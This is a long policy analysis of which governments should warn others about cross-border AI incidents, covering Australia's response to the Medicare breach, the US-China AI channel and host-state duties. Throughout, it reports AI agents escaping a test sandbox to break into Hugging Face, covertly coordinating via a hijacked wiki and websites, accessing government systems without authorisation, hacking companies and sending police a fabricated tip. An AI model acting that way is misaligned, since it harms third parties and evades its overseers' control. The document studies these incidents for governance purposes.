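The day after Albanese's UN speech, news agencies reported his complaint that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach (see also ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). OpenAI apologised on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company admitted that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better.

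OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the organisations affected. He said it had since learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information", and to use channels that would reach several parts of a government. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

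A company can reasonably take a day or two to establish the facts before it notifies anyone, because people stop reading emails from a company that raises false alarms. But OpenAI waited 29 days and its own later statement still contradicted the message it sent, so the extra time did not make the message accurate. Kwon's conclusion matches the rule for nuclear accidents and air crashes, which allows an incomplete first notice.

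By early October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended. It was spending more than $500,000 a day to search for such incidents, using about 7,000 processors to go through roughly 50 petabytes of data. When a company learns of an incident depends on how hard it looks. A legal deadline that starts when the company becomes aware would never have started for the Medicare breach if OpenAI had chosen not to search its old runs.

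Anthropic told the same committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised contact between its models and Australian government systems. But its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, could not say whether customers had used the models on such systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data. If one of them were responsible for an incident, the developer's government would learn nothing by questioning Anthropic, and only the operator state could get the facts.

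### Australia's planned law

The Australian government ordered a rapid review and published its terms of reference on 24 September. The prime minister's department led the work with the national cyber security coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's signals intelligence and cyber defence agency), the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia itself. The review was to examine what AI companies should have to tell the government, how agencies should pass the information on, and whether existing offences and penalties were enough. The terms also mention Australia's work towards common international standards for reporting safety incidents.

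On 10 November the government released 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It withheld the review's findings, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The unpublished findings may include what Washington knew or where the agent had run.

Three of the recommendations bear directly on who must tell whom, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026):

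- Recommendation 3 asks the government to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents.
- Recommendation 4 asks it to explore ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for companies that disclose them.
- Recommendation 8 asks departments to consider changes to criminal law. One option is an offence for a company that develops a harmful model and fails to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

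The Australian government plans to bring AI legislation to parliament in 2027 and set up an AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that do not quickly notify the government of cyber incidents or do not allow independent checks of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic told the October hearing that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

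For Australia this is a sensible response, because OpenAI would have to report directly to Canberra, and presumably somewhere better than a public inbox.

The law's reach will depend on its wording, which has not yet been published. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) describes safeguards for AI companies "when operating in Australia". OpenAI operates there, but the model that entered the Medicare portal was an internal one that Australians could not buy. A law that covered only products on the Australian market would not apply to the incident that prompted it. Albanese did not directly answer a reporter who asked whether the June breach would have violated the proposed rules.

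Recommendations 4 and 8 also conflict. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argues that the people in charge of AI companies should face criminal liability, because the companies are so rich that fines hardly hurt them. He has a point about fines, but an executive who could be prosecuted for what an agent did has a strong reason to stay quiet about an intrusion that the victim hasn't noticed. Kwon admits that the Medicare breach might have been such an intrusion. The recommendations point to a possible solution in Australia's existing "Limited Use" protections, which restrict what agencies can do with information that a company shares about a cyber incident. Prosecutors could still bring a case using other evidence, so the protections may not reassure the company's lawyers.

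Recommendations 3 and 4 are about what companies tell Australia. They would not require Australia to tell New Zealand if a report showed that the same agent had also been in New Zealand's systems.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped from the testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. Fortune (2026), drawing on the company's 37-page account, reported that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were doing this. METR and Redwood Research, independent research groups that OpenAI asked to analyse the events, focused on 7 to 13 July.

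The break-in became public before anyone outside OpenAI could be sure whose agents were responsible. According to Senator Blumenthal's letter, OpenAI first disclosed on 21 July that the agents were its own. That was eight days after the end of the week that METR and Redwood examined, a much shorter delay than in the Medicare case. OpenAI's procedures may have helped, but the disclosure was probably quicker because Hugging Face and its users already knew that something had happened, so OpenAI could not have kept the incident to itself for long.

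OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, the clearest case in 2026 of a company reporting an agent's intrusion to a foreign public authority with the power to ask further questions. But the report may have been voluntary, given the dispute over whether the AI Act required it, and California's officials thought the break-in fell below the threshold in their own law. The AI Office therefore had a stronger legal claim to information about the incident than the regulator in California, OpenAI's home state.

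Less is known about what the federal government heard. The National (2026) reported on 23 July that it was unclear whether OpenAI had notified the White House or the agencies responsible for US cybersecurity. The FBI declined to comment, and the White House's cyber office had not replied. Members of Congress asked for their briefing after reading reports of the incident. Congress is often the last part of government to hear of such things, so their request doesn't prove that the executive branch didn't know.

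Little is public about the AI Office's investigation beyond Uuk's report that the Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. Such questioning can show whether a company met its obligations and may bring out facts that other governments need. It gives little early warning, because it comes after a company has reported a problem and often after the company has fixed it. No public statement shows that the Office passed OpenAI's report to a government outside the EU.

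On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told businesses and government bodies that it was aware of the Hugging Face incident and warned them about the risks of capable AI agents. OpenAI's announcement three days earlier would explain how it knew. An OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal five weeks before the warning, and the agency evidently didn't know. A general warning can help people improve their defences, but Services Australia couldn't learn from this one which server to check, or for which morning in June.

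### Which states could claim a role at Hugging Face

The United States was both the developer state and the operator state, because OpenAI is an American company and ran the test itself. It was also an affected state, because Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York. If only these two companies mattered, the break-in would be a domestic incident, and no government would have to notify another.

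France could reasonably object. Three French entrepreneurs founded Hugging Face, and it has a large office in Paris. If the agents reached systems or data that its French staff were responsible for, France would be an affected state too. Many other countries could make a weaker claim because their researchers and companies keep models on the platform. Existing law is poorly suited to deciding whether harm to a shared platform is harm to every country that relies on it, because such a platform, unlike a polluted river, has no fixed set of countries connected to it.

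The host state is even harder to identify. The testing environment was in some country, but the agents left it and compromised the systems of third parties. Blumenthal's letter also describes agents hijacking public websites to coordinate with one another. A country where one of those websites was hosted would be an affected state, because an intruder had taken over a computer there. It might also count as a host state, because the agents then worked from that computer. Under a rule based on territory, its government could be required to warn about an attack even though it was a victim of that attack.

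The EU received a report because OpenAI sells in Europe, although the EU as such is in none of these positions. Those sales would be a weak basis for requiring the EU to notify other countries, because it knows only what OpenAI chose to put in the report or later admits under questioning.

### A wiki in German

In September OpenAI confirmed another cross-border incident. Earlier in the year its agents had written about 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki, apparently to exchange messages. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

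The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives OpenAI's explanation for treating the two incidents differently. OpenAI had handled the break-in at Hugging Face as a security incident, for which it had an established procedure. It had classed the wiki incident as misalignment, similar to cases it had already described publicly, and so apparently saw no need to tell anyone in particular.

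OpenAI had some grounds for the distinction, since most odd behaviour by a model in training harms nobody and reporting all of it would overwhelm regulators. But the owner of a website that strangers have taken over is unlikely to care how OpenAI classifies the event internally. By choosing the category, the company also chose whether governments would hear about it. The Australian recommendation to include misaligned behaviour in mandatory reporting would remove that choice, at least for incidents in Australia.

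It isn't obvious which government should have received a warning about the wiki. A German-language site may be hosted in Germany, Austria, Switzerland or elsewhere, and its owner may live in another country. The harm was slight, and any warning would have been for information only. Still, the agents used the site to coordinate, and Fortune drew close parallels with the events that led to the attack on Hugging Face in July. An earlier disclosure might have given other companies, and the governments that advise them, a reason to look for the same behaviour.

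### Gemini and the State Department

Fischer and Presta reported that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Unlike in the OpenAI cases, the laboratory was better placed than the developer to see what had gone wrong, because it set the task and ran the test. If the laboratory and Google are under the jurisdiction of different states, the operator state could learn of the intrusion first. Britain was in that position in July, when its AI Security Institute was running Anthropic's model.

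A contract between a developer and a tester can settle who tells the victims, but not which government tells the victims' governments. An outside tester depends on developers for access to their models, and a small laboratory that embarrasses a large company may not get its next model to test. The tester may therefore prefer to tell the developer first and let it decide what to say to others.

By contrast, when a model from Anthropic, an American developer, filed forms on a live US State Department website, the government with authority over the developer was also the one affected. Once Anthropic had told the American authorities, the affected state had its warning, and no foreign government had to be involved. For this purpose, it didn't matter which country the servers were in.

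Warnings could be slow even within one country. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that during a test a Claude model had sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved murder, according to Bot Mutiny. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", and it was not much shorter than the 83 days OpenAI took to email Australia. Distance and diplomacy therefore probably explain only part of the delay in the Medicare case, since in both cases the company first had to find out what its own model had done.

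The governments reacted faster once the victim was their own. The White House demanded immediate disclosure only after Anthropic admitted that its models had used government systems. Australia published the terms of its review one day after Albanese's speech. In the months between the Hugging Face break-in and October, most of the known victims were companies or foreigners, and Washington announced nothing comparable.

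### The warnings compared

In the table, delay is the time from the event to the first known warning, unless the entry gives another starting point. "Unclear" means public accounts conflict or do not settle the point.

| Incident | Developer, host and affected states | Who discovered it | Who told whom | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June | Developer: United States. Host: unclear. Affected: Australia | OpenAI, in a later search of its records | OpenAI emailed Services Australia; Albanese told the UN General Assembly | 83 days to the email; about 92 to the prime minister's office |
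| Hugging Face, July | Developer: United States. Host: unclear. Affected: United States, arguably France and others | The hack was public before OpenAI said whose agents had done it | OpenAI told the public and the EU AI Office | Eight days from 13 July to OpenAI's public statement |
| German-language wiki | Developer: United States. Host: unclear. Affected: perhaps Germany | OpenAI employees; Reuters made it public | Reuters told the public, then OpenAI confirmed it | Weeks after employees knew |
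| Gemini test | Developer: United States. Operator: the laboratory's state. Host: unclear. Affected: the three companies' states | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| State Department website | Developer and affected: United States. Host: unclear | Apparently Anthropic | Anthropic disclosed it | Unclear |
| Philadelphia police | Developer and affected: United States. Host: unclear | Anthropic | Anthropic disclosed it | About two months |

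Companies delivered most of these warnings, and a news agency delivered one. The table shows no known case of a developer state, host state or operator state notifying another government. Albanese's speech is the only example here of a government giving the news to other states.

The present arrangement arguably worked in the Australian case. OpenAI found its own mistake, told the victim and apologised, and the Australian government got what it needed without involving the State Department. The company knew more than any government did and could give the agency technical evidence directly. But the outcome depended on OpenAI's willingness to search its records and send the email, and on someone in Canberra reading it. In the wiki case, OpenAI decided that an incident did not call for a warning.

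### Incidents that stay hidden

Any list of known incidents leaves out those that companies, victims and governments never disclosed. OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations, but only a handful are publicly known. The others may include foreign ministries that heard through official channels, or small firms that deleted the email as spam, so the pattern in the table could change if OpenAI published its list.

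The known cases also come from a few American companies that journalists, legislators and outside researchers watch closely. They provide very little evidence about how a Chinese developer, or a government that owned the laboratory, would behave, and none about a customer who runs an open model on private servers and does not want to be found. The American companies may look bad here partly because they have disclosed more.

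The evidence also doesn't cover secret warnings between governments that share intelligence. It supports the claim that no government publicly notified another in these cases, but not the stronger claim that governments never warned each other.

Because these incidents did limited harm, they may not show how a government would act in an emergency like the hospital case. OpenAI has found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed in Australia, and none of the incidents in the table is known to have injured anybody. A government that says nothing about a breached statistics portal might still give notice if hospitals were failing. It might also hesitate longer, because the company, the insurers and the lawyers would have far more at stake.

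The delays are more informative, because they arose before anyone had decided how serious the incident was. OpenAI could not have known in June that its agent had done little damage, because it did not know the agent had been in the portal. When it found out in August, it spent four weeks establishing facts that Services Australia could have helped establish in days. If the agent had still been inside the portal on 12 August, Australia would not have learned of it until at least 10 September.

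## What governments have agreed about warning each other of AI incidents

American and Chinese officials discussed warning each other of AI incidents when they met in New York on the weekend of 19 and 20 September 2026, about ten days after OpenAI emailed Services Australia. Within a week their leaders had agreed to set up a channel for these warnings. Singapore has since proposed a wider scheme, and several international bodies already work on AI safety. But no arrangement so far appears to give a named state a clear duty to warn another.

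### The American proposal

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start government talks on AI. The last official round was in May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). In September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents with potential national security implications. TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) adds that it was unclear which agencies would run the system or what would trigger an alert.

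The same article describes a case that such a system might have to handle. In the spring, according to unnamed sources, the United States came close to intercepting a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An intelligence report had wrongly suggested, based on a chatbot's inaccurate answer, that the ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report again.

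In that case the United States was the operator state, and China would have been the affected state. The incident had national security implications, but the United States would have had to tell a rival that it had nearly boarded a Chinese ship by mistake. A promise to warn about "incidents" doesn't make clear whether a near miss like this one counts.

### Two accounts of one agreement

The White House published its account of the summit on 25 September, and China published its own the next day. Both governments agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents, but their accounts word this differently, which could matter later.

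The White House text refers to "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text refers to "AI incidents". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed on the new term, but the Chinese government did not use it in its English text. The difference doesn't matter if the two terms mean the same thing, but a government that later wanted to avoid giving a warning could argue that an ordinary chatbot or a small open model is not super intelligence.

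The American text also says the two countries "established" a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese text says they agreed to establish it, with the next exchange "in November", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's statement on the summit was one page long and gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The statement also announced that the two militaries would sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications. An AI accident that looked like an attack might therefore fall under either channel.

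Bessent came closest to saying which state must warn the other. In November he said the United States and China were setting up a direct line on which each could quickly alert the other to serious incidents involving *its* models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). This most naturally means that the developer's state gives the warning. Under that reading, if an American company's agent broke into Chinese hospitals' systems, the United States would have to alert China, wherever the servers were.

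The pronoun is weak evidence, because "its models" could also mean the models a government itself uses or those that run on its territory. Chinese companies release many models that anyone can download, and if a criminal in State D used one to attack an American bank, China might not know about it. Bessent was also giving the American view, and neither government's September text contains this formula.

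### Whether the November round took place

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Bessent had said that this meeting would advance the new dialogue, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had already interpreted the White House's phrase "next exchange" as a reference to the meeting. Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes noted that the governments had announced no separate date for the AI talks.

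The leaders did discuss AI, so the November round took place if a conversation between presidents counts as an exchange. Bessent said on 20 November that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report on his remarks, doesn't mention the incident channel. It is unclear whether officials also met to work out the alerts, and they may have done so privately. The military accord is no more detailed than the channel. Neither side had explained by late November how the accord would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

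The channel's staffing could affect whether a warning reaches Beijing. Bessent runs the Treasury, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the September talks within consultations on economic and trade issues. But the White House's task force has asked a Pentagon official to work out how American companies should report incidents. Unless someone connects the two departments, OpenAI's report could reach the Pentagon but not the officials who talk to Beijing about AI.

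### A telephone line or a duty to call

The American and Chinese announcements are political statements, and nothing in them suggests that either government meant to create a legal obligation. Even if a court treated their shared wording as binding, the two governments would have to establish a channel but would not have to use it.

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link, later known as the hotline. Their memorandum dealt with cables, teleprinters and routes, and left each government free to decide when to send a message. A second agreement, signed in 1971, required each to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The state whose weapon was involved also had to do everything it could to make the weapon harmless.

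The American and Chinese channel is comparable to the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. To match the 1971 US-Soviet agreement, Washington and Beijing would also have to agree which events require a call. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that they have not agreed which incidents deserve a warning or what each side should do after receiving one. Either could then mistake a technical failure for an attack. The 1971 negotiators had an easier job, because a nuclear detonation is hard to confuse with anything else.

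### When the victims are in a third country

Even a perfectly working channel between the United States and China would not entitle other countries to a warning, because an agreement between two states normally creates no rights for a third. If State A in the hospital case is the United States, the channel would alert State C's government if State C is China, but not if it is Kenya. The Medicare breach involved an American developer and an Australian victim, so the channel would not have informed Australia any sooner.

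Bessent's formula depends on whose model was involved and doesn't mention where the victims are. Read literally, it would have the United States tell China about an attack on Kenyan hospitals without requiring anyone to tell Kenya. A useful warning would also describe the flaw in the scheduling software, and China's intelligence services could exploit that flaw before the Kenyan hospitals had fixed it. American agencies could do the same if China sent the warning. A two-state channel therefore needs a rule on when the recipient may pass a warning on, and perhaps one requiring the sender to tell the victim first.

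The channel between Washington and Beijing also leaves out host states. In November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, AsiaOne reports. A Chinese company that rents computing power this way may be running its AI agent in a third country. Officials there could see unusual traffic leaving the data centre but could not use the channel to report it.

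George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group quoted by TechSpot, expects the mechanism to set a precedent that other countries may follow. If many pairs of countries did so, the gaps would shrink slowly. Linking every pair of the 193 UN members would take 18,528 channels, while a shared office, like the IAEA's for nuclear accidents, needs one connection per country. The countries least likely to get a bilateral channel are those with no AI company that other governments want information about.

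### Singapore's pilot

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a more open arrangement at a leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland on 28 October 2026, five weeks after Australia made the Medicare breach public. He suggested that interested parties and countries jointly launch a pilot for reporting AI incidents, starting with a "practical and flexible approach", according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* (2026).

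The word "interested" makes participation voluntary. A country with no frontier laboratory could join, which is an advantage over the American and Chinese channel. But a pilot helps State C only if State A also joins, and participation by the United States and China matters more than participation by small states, however many join. If companies take part directly, State C's government might get a report from State A's company without waiting for State A. Otherwise, each government must first find out what its companies know.

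Aviation offers two different models for such a pilot project. One is Annex 13, under which specified states notify other specified states after an accident. The other is confidential reporting, such as the system NASA has run for American aviation since 1976. Pilots and controllers report mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes the names before it shares the lessons. A large part of the reason they report is that the regulator that could punish them is a separate agency.

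Confidential reporting would suit AI companies that fear embarrassment, and it would probably collect near misses that no law now covers. But it would work poorly for urgent warnings. Other countries can learn which failures to look for from a report that omits the company's name, but State C's hospitals need to know that night whose agent is in their network and who can stop it. A pilot meant to serve both purposes would need an urgent route for reports that include names.

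### The OECD, the safety institutes, the Council of Europe and the UN

In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. It lists 29 items an incident report can contain, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses the framework. If State A and State C both used it, an official in one could read the other's report without guessing what "severe" meant. But the framework is voluntary. It doesn't make the developer state, the host state or anyone else responsible for sending a report, and it sets no deadline.

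The international network of AI safety institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the EU, and later changed its name to emphasise measurement and evaluation. China was not a founding member. The network's founding statement covers research, testing methods and shared guidance, but contains no duty to notify. The network may still matter because its members employ people who can read an agent's logs and know their counterparts abroad. When the British institute lost control of Mythos 5 in July, a call to its American counterpart would have linked the operator state to the developer state without involving a foreign ministry, but nothing required the institute to call.

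Only the Council of Europe's AI convention contains something like a legal duty to warn other states. Article 25 requires parties, "as appropriate", to exchange relevant and useful information about aspects of AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, including risks that arise in research or in the private sector. It also encourages them to include states that are not parties in these exchanges. State C could argue that an agent disabling its hospitals threatens the right to life, and that State A must therefore share what it knows.

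That argument has some force, but "as appropriate" gives State A wide discretion, and Article 25 has no deadline and no test for choosing between State A and State B. The convention also does not cover national defence. It excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. The agent in the Medicare portal was an experimental model, so Australia would have had to rely on the human rights exception.

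The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has the widest membership but the least to do with emergencies. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 as an annual meeting on non-military AI. The resolution provides for a summary by the two chairs, but not for any state to notify another. States in State C's position could use the meetings to ask for such a rule, but they would meet resistance from the United States, the most likely developer state. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI.

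| Arrangement | Who must warn | Whom | About what | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China channel | Not stated; in Bessent's account, the state whose models are involved | The other government | "Serious" incidents, undefined | No sign that it does |
| Singapore's pilot (proposed) | Nobody; participants volunteer | Other participants, presumably | AI incidents | No |
| OECD framework | Nobody | Nobody in particular | A format for describing incidents | No |
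| Network of safety institutes | Nobody | Members can consult each other | Testing and research | No |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 25 | Each party, "as appropriate" | Other parties | Significant effects on human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Yes, once in force, but loosely |
| UN dialogue | Nobody | Nobody | AI governance in general | No |

### Are voluntary channels good enough?

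Supporters of voluntary channels can argue that they are faster to agree on than treaties, though the difference is smaller than it looks. Bessent described the proposal on about 20 September, and both governments had agreed to it by the 26th. A treaty would need the consent of two thirds of the US Senate, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails. But governments adopted the nuclear notification convention only five months after Chernobyl, and more than two months after the Washington summit there is no public sign that anyone is staffing the AI channel.

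The better argument is that governments that distrust each other may be willing to exchange limited warnings long before they would accept inspections or a court. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a speaker named Edelman says the two governments are talking out of mutual interest rather than trust. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by ThePrint, thinks both want to be able to manage a cross-border crisis.

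Secrecy also helps, because a government may admit to a rival in private what it would never put in a public notice, particularly if a military system was involved. The nuclear convention allows for this reluctance by making notification voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would give notice of them.

Governments can drop a voluntary channel as easily as they set it up. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that the AI channel opened in Geneva in 2024 did not continue after the American administration changed. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a more durable version, modelled on the regular talks between the United States and China about safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow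 and both sides get something practical out of them.

The maritime talks are a fair model, but they show the limits of the approach. China cancelled them in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. In February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Both episodes came at moments of high tension, when an AI accident would be easiest to mistake for an attack. Even a treaty would not have forced the minister to take the call, though it would have made refusing a breach.

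Voluntary warning channels give the least protection to countries outside them. The United States has a selfish reason to warn China about a runaway agent, because China might otherwise retaliate, but it has no such reason to warn Kenya. African governments stopped reporting meningitis mainly where nobody was likely to notice. A developer's state that can choose whom to warn will face the same temptation to stay silent when victims can't trace the agent themselves.

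## Duties based on the company, the computers or the territory

A rule that named the state responsible for a warning would take that choice away. There are five plausible versions:

- The developer state notifies.
- The host state notifies.
- The affected state notifies.
- Whichever state learns of the incident first notifies.
- One lead state notifies, and other states have back-up duties in case it doesn't.

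No government appears to have adopted any of these rules for AI, so comparing them relies on past incidents, a few exercises and a lot of reasoning. The duty to notify should fall on a government that is likely to know about the incident, can help to stop it and has little reason to conceal it. The rule should not leave cases in which no government has to notify, and a company should not be able to escape it by moving its office or its computers. Duplicate warnings are a smaller problem because State C can ignore the extra ones.

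### Who could see ten real incidents

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026), the full account of the ten-incident stress test, provides the best evidence on who holds information about an incident. For each incident, it records what evidence was missing and, where possible, who held it.

| Incident | Who noticed | Who held missing evidence |
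|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers using Anthropic's coding tool | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Sexualised fake images made with xAI's Grok | Users of X, then regulators in 12 jurisdictions | xAI |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Outside security researchers | Moltbook |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | OpenAI, from its own data; also lawsuits and the press | AI developers |
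| Agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer | The maintainer | The agent's operator, whom nobody identified |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Indian authorities | Indian investigators and OpenAI |
| Israeli army's AI targeting systems | Journalists | Mainly the Israeli army |
| Violent chats of a Canadian school shooter | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Russian influence campaign | Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors | Russian military intelligence and AI developers |
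| Russian websites planting propaganda in AI training data | The same groups | AI developers |

Many different people can notice that something is wrong, but far fewer can explain it. A developer noticed the warning signs in only three of the ten cases: the hacking campaign, the psychological harm and the shooter's chats. But AI developers held at least some of the missing evidence in seven.

The Canadian case shows that a government may have little to pass on. OpenAI closed the user's account for violent activity but did not alert the police, because it judged that the threat fell below its threshold for a credible and imminent risk. The user later carried out a mass shooting in British Columbia. Only OpenAI had read the chats, so the United States could not have warned Canada about them.

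The researchers' notes on missing evidence don't mention a cloud company in any of the ten cases. This is weak evidence against a rule that relies on the host state, because the researchers weren't looking for cloud companies in particular.

Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents to cover many kinds of risk, including awkward ones, so the proportions don't predict what future incidents will look like. They used public documents to assess whether each incident deserved an international response, but did not test which state should have started it.

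### The developer state notifies

The duty to notify could fall on State A, the developer's state, because its company has the logs and can stop the agent wherever the servers are, and its government can order the company to do so. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) supports this case. It found that governments in a simulated crisis depended on whatever information the developer chose to share.

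The rule would also be simple to run. Nearly all of the most capable models come from the United States and China, so those two governments would make most of the notifications, and other states would know which government to contact.

State A still needs a report from its company. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a strict rule for the United States under which a company would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk to national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the company would have to tell a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. The agency could then coordinate an emergency effort to contain the harm and examine the model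 itself.

This definition is better than most for early warning because it covers an agent that nearly reached the hospitals as well as one that did. Ortega argues by analogy, modelling the proposal on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous biological agents, and illustrating it with an invented phishing attack. The proposal covers only models that the public can already use, so it would leave out the experimental agent in the Medicare portal. Because it is a domestic proposal, the US government would receive the information, but nobody would have a duty to send it abroad.

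The main objection to a developer-state duty is that the government best placed to warn also has the most to lose by doing so. Chatham House (2026) argues that the United States and China put national advantage before cooperation, and that the United States, as home to many of the largest AI companies, has no incentive to constrain the industry. That may be too pessimistic about warnings. Telling Kenya about a runaway agent is a much smaller step than regulating the company that built it, and the White House did demand disclosure in October, although only after models had entered government systems. Still, State A would have to issue a warning that could lead to lawsuits and lost customers for its own company.

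A company could try to avoid a rule based on its location by moving. Relocating a headquarters and thousands of engineers is slow and expensive, but setting up a foreign subsidiary that formally owns the model is cheap. The rule would therefore have to place the duty to notify on the state where the company is actually run.

A company seeking a lenient jurisdiction would have many to choose from. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers 27 reporting provisions, 19 of which state no consequence for failing to report. India deliberately keeps its national AI incident database free of penalties so that people will use it, and this may produce more reports there than a large fine would.

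### The host state notifies

State B can send officials to the data centre and have the machines switched off even if the company and State A refuse to help, and neither of them can deny that the machines are in State B.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that a cloud provider or host government could reasonably be expected to find a violation of such an agreement on its own computers or territory sooner than an international inspector would, and to report it. It would have a reason to report, because others could infer from its silence that it was complicit.

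The argument is weaker for the hospital attack. A host may well know more than a foreign inspector, but the company running the model would usually know more than the host. Baker and colleagues are also writing about projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, whereas the hospital agent might need only a few machines for a night. A host that noticed nothing would look just as guilty as one that hid what it knew. The suggestion appears briefly in a list of options for further work, and nobody has tested it.

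### What a cloud company can see

State B's knowledge depends on the cloud company. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what such a company can learn about its customers. It knows who pays the bill and has basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. From these, it could probably work out whether a customer was training a large model or running one, and how much computing the job had used. It would need access to the customer's code and data to check what data went into a model or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

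In the hospital case, State B's government could therefore learn that a firm from State A was running a model on certain machines, but not that the model was changing settings in a hospital.

The host may see even less in future, because some newer chips offer confidential computing, which can hide a customer's work from the owner of the machine. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this, but it would also hide the agent. Heim and colleagues hope the same technology will eventually let customers prove facts about their models without revealing the rest. That would help with a planned inspection, but not much with an accident the customer hasn't noticed.

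A cloud company's records are more useful once somebody else has reported an attack. If State C sent State B the internet address of an attacking machine, the cloud company could match the address to an account and suspend it. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers might disable an AI system that was spreading like a computer worm. State B is therefore a good state to ask for help, even if it is unlikely to give the first warning.

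It is also somewhat unclear which state is the host. Heim and colleagues focus on the companies that own data centres rather than the buildings, because the company keeps the customer records. If the data centre in State B belongs to an American group, those records and the security staff may be in the United States, and State B may have authority over little more than the building. Where a developer owns its data centres, as Google does, the cloud provider's report comes from the developer itself.

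A 2023 US executive order called for cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers and to report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Even if the order had survived, its reporting duty would not have applied to customers running an agent that was already trained.

### Proposals for regulating the cloud

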